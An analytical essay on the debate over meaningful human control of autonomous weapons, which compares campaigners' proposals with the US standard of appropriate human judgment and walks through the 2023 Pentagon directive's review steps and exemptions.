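The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion also has a problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the case to that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A commander can similarly be responsible for an earlier decision to release a weapon. The two philosophers disagree with Peter Asaro, an early supporter of a ban, who holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to begin every attack. They partly agree with another scholar,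 Roorda, who argues that commanders who have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, keep control even without an operator at the moment of attack.

But the philosophers do not think the procedure alone is enough. A general would have to understand the weapon's range and accuracy, how it will behave among civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off in time, and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can assess all of this in practice just because a rule requires it.

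Roff and Moyes think existing law can settle much of the question of responsibility if people keep treating these weapons as tools. Commanders who order a crime are responsible for it, but those who negligently fail to prevent one are responsible only if they had effective control of the forces involved. Because the law already makes control a condition of blame for such negligence, a military has a perverse incentive to keep control vague, as officers who never had it are harder to convict.

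### The argument from dignity

The third argument does not depend on whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than people do:

1. A decision to kill respects the victim's dignity only if someone capable of moral judgment has deliberated about it.
2. A weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile does not deliberate.
3. Therefore, letting it decide whom to kill violates dignity, even if the target is lawful and the weapon is accurate.

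The ICRC calls such killing "death by algorithm". It adds that a person may decline to kill someone even when the law allows it, and that this restraint is impossible when no person makes the decision.

Better technology might weaken the other two arguments, but it would not weaken this one. However, the first premise is hard to apply to war as people have long fought it. A gunner who shells a trench does not deliberate about the individuals in it, and few people think that shelling them wrongs them in a way that shooting them with a rifle would not. A defender could reply that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench and the people in it, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that its victims exist. This difference in how specific the decision was seems real, but it is not obvious how specific a decision must be to respect someone's dignity.

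The scope of the argument is also unclear. The ICRC acknowledges that people who share the concern do not always say whether it rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those aimed directly at people. Its own proposal would rule out those designed or used to target people. But a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews on the basis of a target profile, so the distinction would be difficult to defend on grounds of dignity alone. It makes more sense in combination with the legal argument, because software would struggle to recognise that a person is surrendering or is a civilian, while a tank is much easier to identify.

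### What counts as one attack

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research noticed early on that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what they wanted to control. Its *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* lists three possibilities: the weapon system, its critical functions (chiefly selecting and engaging targets), or individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* reports that most delegations to the later talks stressed the importance of human control in general. Fewer committed to the narrowest option, control over individual attacks. Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of that option.

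Even the term "individual attack" is imprecise. Lawyers generally accept that one attack can involve many shots at several objects, but they haven't settled how close together the objects must be or how long an attack can last. Article 36 accepted from the start that an attack may include several specific targets. It objected to a weapon that carries out several attacks, each of which needs its own timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

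Suppose a commander has three days to destroy twelve enemy radars at four sites, using drones like the Harpy. If human control applies to the operation as a whole, the commander makes one decision before the first launch. If it applies to each attack, and each site counts as one attack, the commander makes four decisions and can check each time who is living near the site. If it applies to each target, a person makes twelve decisions, perhaps by looking at an image of each target from the drones' cameras.

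Suppose that refugees camp beside the fourth site on the second day. If the commander controls the operation as a whole, the original judgment did not account for them, and someone has to notice them and call the drones back. If the commander controls each attack, he or she should learn of them before launching at that site. If a person controls each target, that person might see refugees who arrive while the drone is in the air, but only if the image shows a wide enough area and there is enough time to look.

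The choice of unit also affects how much meaningful human control differs from the US standard. Meaningful human control requires little more than the time limits already in the 2012 directive if the unit is the whole operation. If the unit is a single target, it requires per-action approval, so a ship's defensive guns could not fire at a salvo of missiles until someone had approved each shot. The disagreement with Washington is sharpest between these two cases, over weapons that would continue from one group of targets to the next.

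Roff and Moyes would forbid that. They would require a person at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make legal judgments, to order each new attack. Approval from a distant headquarters would not be enough. They worry that autonomy will otherwise stretch the meaning of "attack" until the commander knows almost nothing about the places the weapon will strike. But their rule depends on where one attack ends and the next begins, and they concede that nobody has defined an attack in practical terms.

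Article 36's wording seems to permit one attack on the whole tank formation, but if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it does not settle whether drones that hunt them down are still carrying out that attack. The American definitions have much the same difficulty. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and number of strikes are a more practical answer. They work without an exact definition of an attack, because a weapon that can fly for only ten minutes over one valley cannot depart far from the attack its user intended.

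### Accepted weapons that would fail

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published their primer while at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They mainly object that strict versions of the demand describe a kind of control that soldiers have rarely had. The robot arms control committee wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, but people have attacked without it since at least the invention of the catapult. The committee also wanted a way to abort every attack, but even a soldier with a sling could not stop the stone after releasing it.

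Modern examples are harder to reconcile with the committee's position. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have seconds to decide. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that people supervise without having to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre think that people meaningfully control all of these. They would not say the same of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no idea what the button does.

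The primer's own definition of meaningful human control has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon effectively. The third part covers most of system-level control, and the primer cites the Pentagon directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and training as examples of it. On this reading, the American standard and the campaigners' phrase are nearly compatible.

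The objection is sound against the committee's version but much weaker against the others. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information to the committee's "full" awareness. The comparison with the sling also leaves out time. A stone is in the air for a few seconds and goes roughly where the thrower aimed it, so the ability to abort would add little. That ability is worth more with a drone that searches for nine hours, because circumstances can easily change during the search.

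Supporters of meaningful human control also do not have to condemn the defensive systems. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons for short periods, against military objects, away from civilians and supervised by an operator who can intervene. Its proposals would mostly make this practice law before armies abandon it.

Another objection is that people are not very good at the task, and autonomous weapons could in theory do better. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that proposes "meaningful human certification" as an alternative, points to research on psychological biases that lead people to overlook relevant information under time pressure. It cites the American F-15 pilots in Operation Provide Comfort who mistook two friendly helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and shot them down.

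The ICRC answers that this is the wrong comparison. People will be using the weapons either way, it says, so the question is whether they do more harm when they choose the targets themselves or when they don't. That correction is useful, but the ICRC then asserts that autonomous weapons make every existing difficulty worse, and it argues this from how the weapons work, without comparing error rates. Its reasoning is persuasive for a crowded city, but a well-tested machine might make fewer mistakes than a pilot with three seconds to identify a helicopter.

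### The pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, raised a deeper problem by studying how Western air forces choose their targets. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she attended targeting courses, observed exercises and war games, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. NATO divides targeting into six phases, which begin with the commander's objectives and go on to developing a target list and choosing weapons. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the first phase starts. By one estimate she gives, intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work.

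Her case study in the ICRC blog's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target.

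The pilot flies to within bombing range of the compound, but usually cannot see it through the cloud. Someone has already loaded the coordinates into the aircraft. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide them down. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, and may not even need to ask permission to strike when the risk of civilian harm is low.

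This pilot looks uncomfortably like the person who presses a button when a light comes on, even though the strike is routine and the pilot is in the cockpit. Ekelhof concludes that whether the operator controls the weapon may be the wrong question, and she would rather ask how the military organisation as a whole keeps control of its critical targeting decisions. In her account, control is shared among the people who set objectives, develop targets, estimate civilian harm and select weapons, and there may be no single ultimate decision.

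Her evidence is good on how the process works, but one illustrative mission cannot show how common such strikes are. Urgent strikes against targets that appear during a mission can be very different. The pilot may have more responsibility for applying the law, or may know even less about the target.

Roff partly answers the criticism in a later piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She writes that the concept never meant physical control of the weapon and always included the wider systems that people create to manage war. The 2016 briefing does describe control before, during and after the use of force, and Article 36's original list required information for "others responsible for attack planning" as well as for the operator.

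The F-16 strike would therefore probably pass their test, because somebody studied the compound, estimated who would die there and approved the attack, even if that person was not the pilot. Ekelhof's example is a weak objection to the demand that people control each attack, though it is a strong one to any version that considers only the operator.

The pilot can reasonably trust the planners because they chose the compound. If an autonomous weapon finds its own targets, everyone in the chain may do their job properly without anyone having chosen what it hits. The planners can compensate by studying the whole area in which the weapon may strike, but this becomes less realistic as the area grows.

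## The American reply: judgment exercised before the weapon is released, 2016 to 2020

American diplomats had been making a similar point about the chain of decisions since April 2016, two years before Ekelhof's study. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Michael Meier (2016) told the UN weapons talks in Geneva, on behalf of the US delegation, that the relationship between people and machines matters throughout a weapon's development and use, not only when someone decides to engage a target. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.) The delegation therefore preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It shared other delegates' concern that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand.

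Meier also wanted the talks to cover only future weapons, which left out existing defences such as Patriot and Aegis. Two years later, a US working paper for the same talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), used both as examples of autonomous weapons for which less human involvement might be better. The paper is the fullest public explanation of the American standard.

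### Why there is no fixed level

The delegation explained the word "appropriate" the day after Meier spoke. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 report by a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, quotes the explanation at length. The delegates acknowledged that some people might find the word too vague, but thought weapons differed too much for one level of judgment to suit them all. The right level would depend on what the weapon does, how its operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, how quickly conditions might change, what the mission is and what kind of risk it involves, and it would keep changing as new technology was developed.

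In 2018 the United States added that the right level of human judgment can differ even between functions of a single weapon. The Phalanx gun, for example, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so making a sailor aim it would only put the ship at risk. The United States also opposed new international standards for how people and machines should work together. It argued that such standards might soon be obsolete, and that a type of weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might later put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives.

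These are good reasons not to set one level for every weapon, but weaker reasons not to set any. Governments set different speed limits for motorways and streets with schools, and can change them when cars improve. The Pentagon could similarly let a ship's guns fire at missiles under supervision and require closer human involvement for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles near a town. The directive already sorts weapons roughly this way to determine which need a senior review, but not to determine how much human judgment each needs.

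### Judgment instead of control

In the working paper, the United States distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike might control every part of the weapon and still exercise little judgment. Roff and Moyes had started from nearly the same example, but the United States concluded from it that control is the wrong thing to measure. In its view, control is useful only for complying with the law of war.

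The paper then argues that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intent better than manual control. A commander wants to hit only certain targets, and rushed or overloaded people can get in the way of that just as a faulty machine can. Automating basic tasks gives an operator more time to understand the wider situation. Taking control away from the operator altogether may even help. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Homing missiles such as the Hellfire and Javelin also steer themselves to a target a person has identified, which makes them more likely to hit it.

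The aircraft example is persuasive but unusually easy. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and the system can detect everything it needs to prevent that. A commander's intention to destroy tanks has more conditions, some of which depend on facts a sensor cannot detect. The paper notes that an attack on an authorised target becomes unintended if the two sides agree on a ceasefire after the launch, and it offers the directive's time limit on engagements as the remedy. The argument works well for a missile that homes in on a chosen target, but less well for a weapon that has to find its own.

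The paper also names studies of the Patriot shootdowns as a source of the directive's approach to training. This is stronger evidence that the accidents influenced the directive than its text alone provides. But the United States concluded that failures often come from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Tornado case, in which the crew reacted as the Army had trained them to.

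### What other governments accepted in 2019

In November 2019 the states in the Geneva talks endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are reproduced in full in the *Final report* (2019) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. The expert group that drafted them works by consensus, so the wording had to be acceptable to both the United States and its critics, and it contains neither side's preferred phrase. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under principle (c), "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law. It may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on the weapon and the operational context.

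Principle (c) is close to the American position, since it allows judgment at several stages and doesn't require any particular amount at the moment of attack. But the states adopted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so supporters of meaningful human control had not given up their demand.

In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes called principle (c) a useful addition, but only as a placeholder. He pointed out that "operational context" could mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea. He also worried that commanders could be held accountable for a weapon because of their place in the chain of command, without being reasonably responsible for what it did, if the military had authorised it to act too widely. He thought armies might gradually get used to this, until responsibility was spread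 so thinly that nobody held it.

The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) state that designers, officials who approve weapons, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions under the law of war, and that using a machine is no excuse. But the commentaries also propose that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions "is not a violation" of that law as such, and that a decision must be judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time. These are ordinary legal rules that also apply to a misfiring howitzer, but they leave Moyes's problem mostly unsolved. Each of these people might make a reasonable decision about a weapon that then attacks a bus, and the wider the weapon's scope, the more often this could happen.

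### The same phrase for all military AI

The Defense Innovation Board finished its report a few weeks before the states met. It recommended five principles for the department's use of AI, the first of which was that people "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment". The board took this standard from the weapons directive and proposed it for every kind of AI, including systems for personnel decisions, healthcare and logistics.

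The Defense Innovation Board compared responsibility to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. It concluded that, to be responsible, commanders need appropriate information about how a system behaves, relevant training and awareness of the situation. It also described responsibility in layers, from the people who design and buy a system to those who use it in combat and those who deal with violations afterwards. It cited Roff and Moyes for the idea of layers, so the two camps were closer on this point than their slogans suggest.

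The department adopted the principles in February 2020 with some changes. In the board's draft, people would remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text, which appears in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, calls for judgment "and care" but omits outcomes. Although everyone remains bound by the law, the omission fits the American view that people answer for their decisions, and that a bad result alone doesn't show that someone decided badly.

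Two of the other principles support system-level control more directly. One requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and the department to test it within those uses. The other requires engineers to make it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### Targets that nobody knew about at launch

The hardest case for the American argument is a weapon that attacks something its commander did not know was there. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) accepts that such an attack can be lawful. Its examples include a system that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at a base, and a minefield in a mountain pass where a commander expects enemy tanks but cannot know which ones will come.

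The paper describes two ways to comply with the rule of distinction. The commander can send the weapon into an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery might shell it. Otherwise, the commander must intend to attack only military objectives, and the weapon must be able to identify them reliably enough. To judge proportionality, the commander must estimate the risk that activating the weapon poses to civilians. Warnings, monitoring and self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms can reduce that risk.

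The paper adds that the legal duties apply to "attacks", and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. That is reasonable for a ship's defences switched on in an empty sea, but for a weapon that searches for targets over land, it raises the difficulty that Roff and Moyes had identified. If activation is not the attack, and nobody makes a decision after it, it is unclear when the commander is supposed to make the legal judgment.

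The 2020 commentaries are more practical and list what a commander should consider before using such a weapon: how many civilians are likely to be in the area while it operates, how well it identifies targets, how many real targets there are, what harm striking those targets may do to civilians, and how well any precautions work. Most of these can be estimated in numbers, at least roughly.

### One weapon in two places

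CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommended that the Geneva talks focus on outcomes, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements, rather than on processes such as human control. As an invented example of what that might involve, suppose a weapon searches for tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets for tanks. It attacks everything it identifies as a tank and has enough munitions to do so. It meets five civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour.

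The expected number of mistaken engagements is then the error rate multiplied by the traffic, the area and the time:

- Over 10 square kilometres for one hour: 0.01 × 5 × 10 × 1 = 0.5
- Over 40 square kilometres for ten hours: 0.01 × 5 × 40 × 10 = 20

Suppose also that the commander has good intelligence about where the tanks are, so the weapon hits nine of them in either case.

| | Smaller release | Larger release |
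|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles met | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected mistaken engagements | 0.5 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one mistake, if errors are independent | About 40% | Almost 100% |
| Tanks hit | 9 | 9 |
| Mistakes as a share of expected strikes | 5% | 69% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both cases, but it does much worse in the larger release because it encounters many more civilians for each tank. Similarly, the Patriot's two mistakes made up a large share of its few engagements in 2003.

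If a person had to approve each target in the larger release and correctly rejected 90% of the mistaken ones, two mistaken engagements would still be expected, four times as many as in the smaller release with no approval. The reviewer would have to catch 97.5% of the mistakes to match the smaller release. Limits on area and time can therefore prevent some of the mistakes that approving each target is meant to prevent, and in this example they prevent more than a fairly good reviewer would. Using both would reduce the expected number to 0.05.

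The result depends on the commander knowing where the tanks are. If the tanks were scattered as evenly as the civilian traffic, searching a fortieth as much would find about a fortieth as many tanks, and the ratio of mistakes to tanks would stay the same. Limits would then reduce total harm without making the attack more proportionate.

The two standards treat these releases differently. A version of meaningful human control that requires a person to approve every target would forbid both releases without that approval. The ICRC's proposals would probably rule out both because civilians are present. Under Article 36's wording, the smaller release might count as one attack on a known group of tanks, while the larger one looks like several attacks that each need a new decision.

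Under the American standard, a commander could exercise judgment before either release, and the standard sets no number of expected mistakes at which the commander should stop. The two releases differ mainly under the law of war. Hitting an expected 0.5 civilian vehicles to destroy nine tanks might well be proportionate, depending on who is in the vehicles. Hitting twenty would be very hard to justify, and a weapon that hits more than twice as many civilian vehicles as tanks is not reliably directed at military objectives.

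### What the calculation takes for granted

The 1% figure has to be right, and it is hard to establish. If testers show the weapon 300 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be 1%, since a weapon with that rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. The rate may also change with the weather, the terrain or the kinds of vehicle on the road. Mistakes can also come in clusters. A weapon that errs only on one model of tractor, but does so every time, might make no mistakes for weeks and then attack thirty farmers on the first day of the harvest.

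The traffic estimate can also be wrong. If a motorway closes and ten times as many cars as estimated drive through the smaller area, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 5.

An enemy can undermine both estimates, for example by fitting civilian lorries with frames and heaters that make them look like tanks to a sensor. If this raised the error rate to 50%, even the smaller release could be expected to cause 25 mistakes. The directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, which should expose some of these tricks, but testers cannot try tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

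Approval of each target is most useful when these assumptions fail. A person might notice that the supposed tanks are towing hay, if the image is clear, the communications link works and there is time to look. But reviewers who see only what the weapon's sensor sees may be fooled too, as the Patriot crew was when its screen showed an incoming missile.

A limit on the number of strikes is a cruder protection, but it doesn't depend on the commander's estimates. If the weapon must stop after ten strikes, it cannot attack more than ten civilian vehicles, however wrong the commander was about the traffic or the error rate. The Defense Innovation Board suggested similar limits for AI systems that might escalate a conflict by accident, and compared them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a preset threshold.

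### Can anyone fail a flexible standard?

The main objection to the American position is that nobody can fail a standard that requires whatever level of judgment is appropriate. Ray Acheson, who was following the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, made a version of this objection a few days after the delegation explained its wording. *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2016) says it was not clear how much human judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed to be permissible. Ten years later, according to Just Security, there was still no formal or agreed definition.

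In *A human touch* (2016), a legal study of the directive's phrase, Dan Saxon of Leiden University College argues that autonomous technology will keep getting faster, and that militaries will feel pressure to use that speed for advantage, until the standard becomes "ineffective and irrelevant". He compares the standard with "coactive design", an approach that treats people and machines as interdependent. He also thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fading. His example is a long-range anti-ship missile that the United States calls semi-autonomous, although it can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

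If Saxon is right, as weapons got faster, less human involvement would count as appropriate, and militaries could reduce it without ever breaking the standard. The 2018 working paper predicts much the same trend but presents it as a good thing, because autonomous functions will be more appropriate than manual control in a growing number of situations.

Still, speed mainly threatens judgment exercised at the last moment. However fast the weapon, a commander can decide beforehand where it may go, how long it may operate and how many times it may strike. Saxon's prediction would come true if commanders also loosened those limits to keep up with an enemy, and the standard has no fixed minimum that would prevent this.

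The best reply to the objection is that the directive accompanies the phrase with requirements for testing, training, interfaces and legal review. The working paper presents these as the practical means of ensuring that weapons do what people intend. A weapon fails some of these requirements if its operators cannot tell what mode it is in, or if it keeps attacking after the time its commander intended, however one defines "appropriate". The 2023 text goes further by calling for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, as Scharre points out.

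Vague words are also common in law. The rule of proportionality sets no number for "excessive", yet few people think the rule is impossible to break. But courts and lawyers give such words meaning by applying them to actual cases and explaining their decisions. The directive had no such body of explained decisions in its first decade, when no weapon is known to have gone through the senior review. Even so, Michael Horowitz told FedScoop before the 2023 revision that the policy had succeeded in establishing a commitment to human judgment.

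The reply is fairly convincing about a weapon's design but much less so about its use. Even if the tank-hunting weapon passed every test with its 1% error rate and its operators understood it perfectly, a commander could still choose the larger release. The directive requires the weapon to finish within the time the commander intends, which doesn't restrain a commander who intends it to run for ten hours. Something else has to rule out that release, such as the law of war, the rules of engagement or conditions the reviewers attached to their approval.

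Such conditions could make the standard much easier to fail. For example, reviewers could approve the weapon for at most an hour at a time, over at most 10 square kilometres, and only where traffic is below a stated level. Commanders must use a weapon as approved, so anyone who sent it out for ten hours would clearly have broken the policy. Without numbers like these, the word "appropriate" leaves the most important decision to the commander's estimate of what is reasonable.

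## The 2023 revision and its approval steps

Officials can attach limits like these to a weapon during the senior review, and many of the changes in the 2023 revision concern how that review works. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new text, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a working group to advise on reviews, and rules for weapons that change after approval.

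Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one was due. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also considers the revision mainly a clarification. The policy needed clarifying because people misunderstood it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recalls that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside it believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

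### Weapons that skip the review

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser. Some exclusions are surprising, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off without any further human decision. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department saw no need to include cyber systems because other policies already governed them. So the directive would not require a senior review of software that chose its own targets in an enemy's computer network.

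The directive also excludes surveillance drones, but only while they are unarmed. Human Rights Watch mentions criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed. The 2023 text makes that harder to repeat. Unless an exemption applies, adding autonomous targeting to an existing weapon requires a senior review, even if the original has been in service for years.

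The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment

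Both kinds of defensive weapon may select only "materiel" as targets, meaning equipment, not people. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new. Hicks also widened the exemption for crewed sites, so a weapon can now defend a site over a network without being located there. In 2012 the drafters wanted people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save lives in a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires by mistake. The directive says an operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene, but it doesn't say what the weapon must do once they have lost contact with it.

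Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements on testing, interfaces, training and legal review. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a checkbox to a procurement process that had none. The requirement should catch some weapons that officials might previously have failed to send for review. Anyone unsure can ask the new working group, which has only an advisory role and draws its members from the policy, research, procurement, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

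### Two approvals, seven points each

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can block it by refusing. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. These two posts were one until the department split it in 2018.

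Formal development begins only after research, prototyping and the first experiments, so engineers can build and try out a new autonomous weapon without a senior review. Horowitz lists the belief that they need one among three myths that he thinks are holding the military back. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition covers prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the second review by describing a weapon it sends to war as an experiment. The directive requires both reviews if the department develops a weapon and then fields it, which implies that a weapon it buys ready-made needs only the second.

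The officials must verify seven points each time, most of which concern the same subjects at both stages.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for appropriate judgment, given how the service plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise it and can use the weapon lawfully |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask for input | No separate point |
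| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of risks to them | No separate point |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and resists tampering and hacking | These protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
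| Training | No separate point | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls and displays | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | The use of AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a final review |

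The 2012 directive listed five points for officials to verify at the first stage and six before fielding. The 2023 revision added the AI principles to both lists. It also added a point to the first list about the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Scharre calls this point important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Oddly, the second list leaves it out, though officials finally have test results to judge it by at that stage. The general testing rules cover unintended engagements, so the tests should still produce the evidence, but the three officials do not have to verify this point again.

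The armed services carry out the legal reviews, which must cover all applicable domestic and international law. The department's General Counsel coordinates on the legal reviews of weapons that are undergoing senior review. A preliminary legal review lets lawyers object before the department has spent heavily on a design, though at that stage they can judge only what the engineers intend to build.

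People who know the process well describe it very differently. Allen, writing about the 2012 version for CSIS, called the review "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist" based on existing rules, and thinks any good weapon should be able to pass. He wants the services to stop fearing the process, so he has a reason to make it sound easy. But both descriptions could be accurate, because a short list can still be hard to satisfy. For example, "Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions" is one line in a table, but meeting that requirement might take years of trials for a weapon that searches the countryside for targets.

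If Horowitz is right that the checklist mostly repeats existing rules, the review mainly adds a requirement that very senior officials check compliance and sign off on the result. It also makes them consider the weapon together with its intended use. Scharre notes that how people use an autonomous weapon can determine whether it is safe, or even lawful. When officials approve a use, they can set operating limits, although the directive does not require them to write down any numbers.

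### A ship's defences and a drone that hunts tanks

The directive's flow chart has four questions. A weapon goes through ordinary procurement if the answer to any of them is "yes," and to senior review if all four answers are "no."

Suppose the Navy wants a new missile defence system for a crewed frigate. In automatic mode, it selects incoming missiles and fires at them, while a sailor watches and can stop it.

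1. Does an earlier senior review already cover it, or will the Navy use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. It is a new design with an automatic mode.
2. Is it a supervised system that defends a crewed ship, vehicle or base against very fast or very numerous attacks, and does it target only equipment? Yes.

The Navy must still record its reasons, test the system, train the crew and obtain a legal review, but no Under Secretary has to approve the system under this directive. The Navy would lose this exemption and need a senior review if it later wanted to send the system after distant aircraft that weren't attacking the ship, because that would no longer be local defence. It would also need one if it removed the sailor's ability to intervene, because the system would no longer be operator-supervised.

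Now suppose the Army wants a drone that an operator releases over a marked area to find and attack any tank inside it.

1. Does an earlier review cover it, or is it only semi-autonomous? No. "Any tank" is a general class of target, so the drone selects its own targets.
2. Is it a supervised defence of a crewed ship, vehicle or base? No. It goes looking for tanks.
3. Is it a supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel? No.
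4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment? No. It carries explosives.

The drone therefore needs two reviews. Before formal development, the three officials would want to know what a commander will learn about the area before launch, whether the drone stops when it reaches the boundary or runs out of time, and how its design and the plans for its use protect people in tractors and buses. They would also review the Army's plan for testing it against decoys and the lawyers' preliminary opinion. The Army could not go ahead without a waiver if any of the three refused. If all approved, it would develop the drone and return for the second review before fielding, with test results, trained operators and a final legal review.

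Small changes to the drone can affect whether it needs review. If an operator picked each tank on a screen and the drone had no other mode, it would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. Adding a mode for finding tanks by itself would make review necessary, even if the Army promised to keep that mode switched off.

The 2023 text does not repeat the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles must not choose their own targets when communications fail. The practical effect is probably the same, because a weapon designed to choose targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and therefore needs review anyway.

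The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is a bigger problem. Scharre noticed that, unlike the exemption for crewed sites, it is not limited to local defence against very fast or very numerous attacks. Under it, the Army could assign its drone to escort robotic supply trucks, with a supervisor watching, and let it attack tanks that might threaten them. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in enemy territory "almost any weapon could be construed as 'defending' the platform". His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon, which could fight a tank formation it happened to come near. The article's reporter points out that enemy tanks count as materiel but usually have people inside.

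Kallenborn is right that the wording allows a lot. Someone would still have to record that the weapon's intended use was defensive, and a supervisor would have to be able to stop it. These requirements make the wording harder to exploit in bad faith, but they are much weaker safeguards than approval by three senior officials. Even an honest official might conclude that a drone clearing the road ahead of a convoy is defending it.

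### Control after approval

After approval, the weapon must still keep to its users' limits on time and area on every mission. The Department of Defense added the area limit only in 2023. If jamming leaves the tank-hunting drone unable to determine whether it is still inside its area, it should ask the operator what to do. If the jamming has also cut the radio link, the drone must break off the attack. This rule works only if the drone can detect that its position is uncertain, because a drone that calculates the wrong position with high confidence would continue the attack.

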